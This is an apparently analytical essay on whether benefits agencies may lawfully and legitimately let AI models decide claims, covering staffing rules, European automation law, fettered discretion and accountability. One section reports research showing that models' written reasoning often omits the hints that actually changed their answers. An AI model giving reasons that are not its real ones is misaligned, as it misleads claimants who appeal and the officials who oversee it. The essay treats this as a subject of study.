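Benefits agencies could usefully adopt the use of a second reader. When an adjudicator rejects a model's view of a pay cut, the model may have made a mistake, or adjudicators may differ on the claim. A colleague who decides the same claim without seeing either answer would help show which it was.

Agencies could also copy the gradual approach, provided that the model has to build a separate record on each kind of decision before it handles that kind alone. Even after 250 reviews without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Success with 250 undisputed layoffs would also be very weak evidence that the model could handle pay cuts. An agency that required 250 reviewed claims of each kind might let a model handle the layoffs within weeks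 but still be sending every pay-cut claim to an adjudicator years later.

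## May this discretion be handed to a machine, and who answers for it?

If a benefits agency copied Utah's phases, most determinations would eventually go out before anyone had read them. The law might forbid or allow this regardless of how well the model judged. Whether the handover would be legitimate is a separate question from whether it would be legal, because legislators can change the law.

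### Who may decide an American claim

The main federal limits on who may decide a benefits claim are staffing rules that require a merit system, in which agencies hire and promote officials for their ability, not their political connections. The Century Foundation's *Merit Staffing in State Employment Service and Unemployment Insurance Programs* traces the requirement to the idea that impartial career employees should make complex governmental decisions. Although a model has no party loyalty, using one may not keep these decisions impartial, because whoever chooses the model and writes its instructions may work for a software vendor or owe their job to the governor.

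The SNAP regulation, in eCFR's *Program administration and personnel requirements*, requires state merit-system employees to interview applicants and certify households, with exceptions for a few groups such as disaster victims. Simple software already does some of the work surrounding certification. According to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program -- Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), bots in Illinois and New Mexico process a household's periodic report if nothing has changed, and pass it to a worker if something has. States need USDA's approval before they use AI, and must explain how they would audit an individual action by the system if a claimant appealed.

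The staffing rules have loosened since then. In March 2025, the Office of Personnel Management's *Certifying the Use of a Merit Personnel System* (2025) withdrew guidance that had limited states to government staff, so states may use contractors unless another law forbids it. In May 2026, USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP): Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) invited states to propose trials in which staff outside the merit system certify households, though the department was still reviewing how the change fits the SNAP statute.

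These changes let more people decide, including contractors' employees, but they don't extend to machines. They show, though, how a state might seek permission to let a machine decide. After Congress renewed the programme in 2008, USDA concluded that the statute requires an interview with a state employee, so a state that wants another arrangement needs a demonstration project and has to evaluate its effects.

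Under eCFR's *Single State agency*, a state Medicaid agency may delegate eligibility decisions and hearings only to a government agency with merit staffing, so it may not delegate them to a software company. The state could reply that it is only using a tool, as it does when a computer checks an applicant's income against wage records. That reply is fairly convincing for an income limit, but much less so if a vendor's model decides whether someone's depression is "disabling".

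Unemployment insurance has the strictest guidance. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 12-01, Change 2* (2021) reserves four activities for merit staff: advising claimants about their own eligibility, analysing the facts to make a determination, making the determination, and supervising the staff who do this work. It also bars automated systems from determining fraud or overpayment, which is what Michigan's software did. The department still lists the letter as active.

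The letter is mainly about contractors, so a state could argue that most of the list does not cover software it runs itself. If the list does apply, an adjudicator's approval of a model's finished analysis of the pay cut is not enough, because the adjudicator has made the determination but may not have analysed the facts. A chatbot would also be doing reserved work if it told the worker, before she resigned, whether she would receive benefits. It may record answers to the agency's set questions.

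The letter uses a test from federal contracting policy, based on whether the decision is final, whether the law is ambiguous, whether the facts recur or are unique, and how much discretion there is over the award. By that test, an undisputed layoff is a much better candidate for outside help than a disputed pay cut.

Claimants also have a constitutional right to a hearing in some cases. New York City used to let welfare recipients contest the loss of their benefits in writing but not in person. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the city had to offer a hearing before it stopped the payments. Recipients had to be allowed to speak and to question hostile witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker had to give reasons based only on the law and the evidence at the hearing. The Court thought letters were a poor substitute for a hearing, partly because recipients cannot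 adapt a letter to what the official seems to care about.

*Goldberg* protects people who already receive benefits, and in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Court let the government stop disability payments before a full hearing. Unemployment claimants have a separate statutory right to a fair hearing if the state denies their claim. The justices who decided *Goldberg* in 1970 had no reason to ask whether the decision-maker must be human. A model that talked with the claimant might meet their objection to letters, since its questions would show the claimant what mattered. But the Court also thought that whoever holds the hearing should not have taken part in the original decision, and a state would have trouble meeting that requirement if it used one model at both stages.

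### Limits on full automation in Europe

German law comes closest to reserving discretion for people. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a fully automatic decision only if another legal provision permits it. The decision must also involve neither *Ermessen* nor a *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is a choice among lawful outcomes. A *Beurteilungsspielraum* is a margin of judgement that the courts largely leave to the official, as when an examiner marks a paper.

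German courts normally decide for themselves what a vague legal term means, so a word like "unreasonable" usually gives the official no margin of judgment that the courts must respect. Read literally, section 35a could therefore let a machine apply such a term even while forbidding it to choose between two permitted outcomes.

Most German social benefits also fall outside the section and come instead under section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The agency must also take account of relevant facts the claimant provides that the automatic process would miss. A worker's explanation of why she quit would probably be such a fact.

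Parliaments are revisiting these laws. The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026) proposes amendments to the Administrative Procedure Act. The Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen* describe a draft law that would let people submit applications and get procedural guidance through a chatbot. Kneidinger and Lohninger's response for the digital rights group epicenter.works, *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), welcomes the idea of a legal framework in principle.

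Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. A legislature can therefore permit automated benefits decisions if it provides those safeguards.

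It seems agencies could avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a model's recommendation might count as the decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

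Legislators have been moving the other way. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. Britain replaced its own version of the article with a more permissive one in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations there can generally make significant decisions by machine if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

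### Is a prompt a fixed policy?

In England and other common-law countries, an official with discretion may not fetter it by applying a fixed policy and refusing to consider anything else. The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). The company had spent about £4 million on gas cylinders costing roughly £20 each, and the ministry refused a grant because its policy excluded items under £25. The House of Lords accepted the policy, provided the ministry was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

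American agencies have more freedom to settle questions by general rule, as when the disability grid decided Carmen Campbell's claim. But they normally have to publish a binding rule and invite comments before it takes effect, so an American lawyer might attack a secret prompt as a rule the agency never properly made.

A prompt that tells a model to treat every pay cut under 20 per cent as reasonable, whatever the worker says, fetters discretion, just as the same instruction would in a staff manual. A prompt that only lists the statutory factors does not fetter it. If the prompt makes 20 per cent a starting point and invites departures, it resembles the policy in *British Oxygen*, and its lawfulness should depend on whether the model ever departs from that figure.

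A fine-tuned model is harder to classify because there may be no written policy. If Colorado trained a model on old determinations, the model might learn to refuse everyone who quit within a week, and a court would find no document stating that rule. This probably still fetters the discretion, since a claimant with something new to say is no better off than under a written policy.

An agency could check whether a model has an open mind, in the courts' sense, by adding new arguments to claims it has refused. The model should reconsider if a worker explains that the lower salary would have breached the terms of her visa, but not if she says that $25 is an unlucky number. Even a model that passed could make an exception only for one person at a time, whereas an official who keeps hearing the same good argument can propose a policy change. Someone would therefore have to read the arguments that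 the model rejects.

### The reason given and the real one

A claimant who wants to appeal needs to know what to argue against. Suppose a model refuses the $35 worker's claim and writes that the employer's losses justified the cut. The worker spends two weeks looking for evidence that the firm was profitable. If the real reason for the refusal was the missing objection, the worker doesn't submit the email that would have won the case. A fresh hearing might correct this, but people often decide whether to seek one based on the letter.

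American courts generally judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, a principle from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). They can also reject a stated reason that was not the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it.

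A model's written reasoning often omits what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and other researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

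Tests that plant hints may exaggerate the problem. Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), checked whether models contradicted themselves without any hint, for example by arguing both that X is larger than Y and that Y is larger than X. GPT-4o mini showed this kind of rationalisation in 13 per cent of cases, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so in only 0.04 per cent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that models nearly always revealed a hint in their reasoning if using it took real work.

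Unfortunately, the influences that should worry a benefits agency can affect a model's decision without any reasoning. A claimant's spelling can count against them this way. All these models are also at least about a year and a half old, and the newest ones may behave differently. Claimants would normally see only the determination, which the model writes after its reasoning and which may leave out more.

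People are unreliable about their reasons too. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right was chosen by 40 per cent and the pair on the far left by 12 per cent, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice the swap, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

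The stocking shoppers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't be compared on a common scale, so it would be rash to call either more honest. But an agency can check a model's reason in a way that it can't check a person's, because an adjudicator who has read the file can't forget it and start again. If the model gives the firm's losses as its reason for refusing the claim, the agency can delete the losses from the file and run the claim again. If the model still refuses, the losses were not needed for the result. They might still have been one of two sufficient reasons, so the agency should then delete the other facts one at a time.

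### Are persuasive reasons enough?

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, defends machine deciders by arguing that we should judge their output and ignore their method, as we would with a machine that diagnoses illness. He proposes a contest in which a program and perhaps ten average performers do the same tasks, and a panel of experts marks the results without knowing which are the program's. To pass, the program only has to do as well as the average performer, because an agency can't staff itself entirely with its best people.

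On questions of law, Volokh would judge a machine by how persuasive its opinions are. A program that can write a winning brief for either side could write the best opinion for each possible result, compare them and issue the most persuasive one. If the experts find that opinion persuasive, they have in effect concluded that the result is right. He proposed a different test for findings of fact, and he thought American constitutions would probably need amending before a machine could be a judge. He also expected hacking and exploitable glitches to be serious practical problems.

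This argument is strong when the alternative is a rushed adjudicator or a year's delay. Volokh's design would also partly solve the problem of false reasons, because the program would choose the result based on the opinion it publishes. Current models do not reliably base their decisions on the reasons they give.

*Generative Misinterpretation* argues that persuasive text is not enough to make a decision legitimate. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein point out that people value computer code for what it does, but usually accept a legal opinion because it records someone working from the legal sources to a conclusion. A language model can write a persuasive opinion without doing that work, so in their view persuasive text is now weaker evidence that anyone has done any legal reasoning.

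They separate this from the question of reliability. A large, careful and perfectly repeatable survey of breakfast-cereal buyers would still be a bad way to measure the temperature of the sun. Similarly, a model that gives the same reading of "unreasonable" every time could still be measuring the wrong thing. They leave open the possibility that models could one day meet the standard. Courts already accept consumer surveys in trademark disputes, after working out how to tell a sound survey from a bad one.

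Volokh has a good answer to part of this. Human judges' opinions are not dependable records of legal work either, as the federal judges in the war crimes experiment showed, so the critics may be comparing models with an idealised judge. But his own test depends heavily on who is on the panel. GPT-4o's strict decision in Posner and Saran's version of that case might have impressed law professors and dismayed experienced judges. And for a borderline pay cut, a good model could probably persuade the panel of either result, which would show that both answers are defensible but not who is entitled to choose between them.

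For benefits claims, that last point seems to matter most. A legislature that writes "unreasonable" into a law gives someone authority to decide the cases the word leaves open. An agency could show that its model decides those cases as well as its staff do and still need the legislature's permission to use the model for them.

### Being heard by a person

Some objections to machine deciders would apply however accurate the machines became. The legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. Unlike a model, an unemployment insurance adjudicator could lose her job next year and have to file a claim. The argument has some force in that setting, but elsewhere it would also disqualify human deciders, such as immigration judges, who do not face deportation themselves.

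Claimants may simply find it fairer to deal with a person, and several experiments have tested this:

| Experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Araujo and colleagues (2020) | 958 people in the Netherlands | Often rated automated decisions as highly as experts' decisions, or higher |
| Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) | US adults, in two experiments | Rated human judges as fairer than AI judges |
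| Yalcin and colleagues (2023) | 1,822 people, in two experiments | Trusted human judges more, especially in emotionally complex cases |
| Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) | 3,249 people in the US and UK | Claimants were less willing than others to accept AI in welfare decisions |

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also found that the gap in perceived fairness shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decision was easier to understand. In some versions, people thought the AI's proceedings were no less fair than a human's. People preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough, and less because they worried that a machine would not let them speak. If that is right, part of the preference could fade as models improve.

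The study by Dong and colleagues matters most here because it included people who claim benefits. It asked participants to weigh slower human decisions against faster AI decisions that contained more mistakes. The public as a whole would accept a modest loss of accuracy for speed, but claimants were more reluctant. People who did not claim benefits overestimated how willing claimants would be, even when the researchers paid them for correct guesses. An agency that relied on a general opinion poll would probably misjudge what its own claimants want.

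All four experiments used imagined decisions, and a procedure can feel fair while producing bad results. Letting each claimant choose between a decision from a model today and one from a person in six weeks would respect their preferences better than a poll, but claimants whose rent is due on Friday have little choice because they can't easily wait.

### Who answers for the decision

In 2025, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, put descriptions of federal humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The government then cancelled more than 1,400 grants. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts how government lawyers later tried to distance the decisions from the chatbot's output. In May 2026 a federal court rejected that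 attempt, ruling that the classifications were the government's own for constitutional purposes because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

The same reasoning would probably apply to a benefits agency that bought a model and wrote its prompt. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court let claimants sue the state for damages over its software's mistakes, and the state settled for $20 million.

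Automation can also leave no one responsible for a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a letter, generated from a computer template, saying that a lump sum would clear his debt, including interest. He paid, and the tax office then demanded more interest. Two of three judges held that the letter did not record a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. A claimant could lose an approval issued by a model on the same reasoning. Australia's social security legislation avoids this by treating a computer's decision as the department head's.

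These cases concern final results, but an agent also makes many smaller choices before it reaches one. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, call these "discretionary micro-decisions", such as what information to include and how to present it. They worry that over time these choices will shift power from human decision-makers to opaque systems that nobody can steer. In the pay-cut claim, an agent might decide to ask the employer first and to stop after one unanswered message to a colleague, though no rule requires either.

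Existing tests reveal little about such habits. Rystrøm and colleagues used a model to help screen 1,304 papers for tests of agents that set realistic, interdependent public-sector tasks and reported cost and fairness as well as performance. No test met all their criteria.

Caseworkers make the same small choices, and Lipsky built his theory on those choices. But a supervisor can ask a caseworker why she stopped after one message, and can discipline or retrain her. To have comparable oversight of an agent, the agency would have to log each step and keep the exact model and prompt, so that an appeal body could rerun the claim. It would also need a named official with the power to change the prompt or withdraw the model. That official could answer for the pattern of decisions, but not for having weighed any one claimant's story, because nobody at the agency would have done so.
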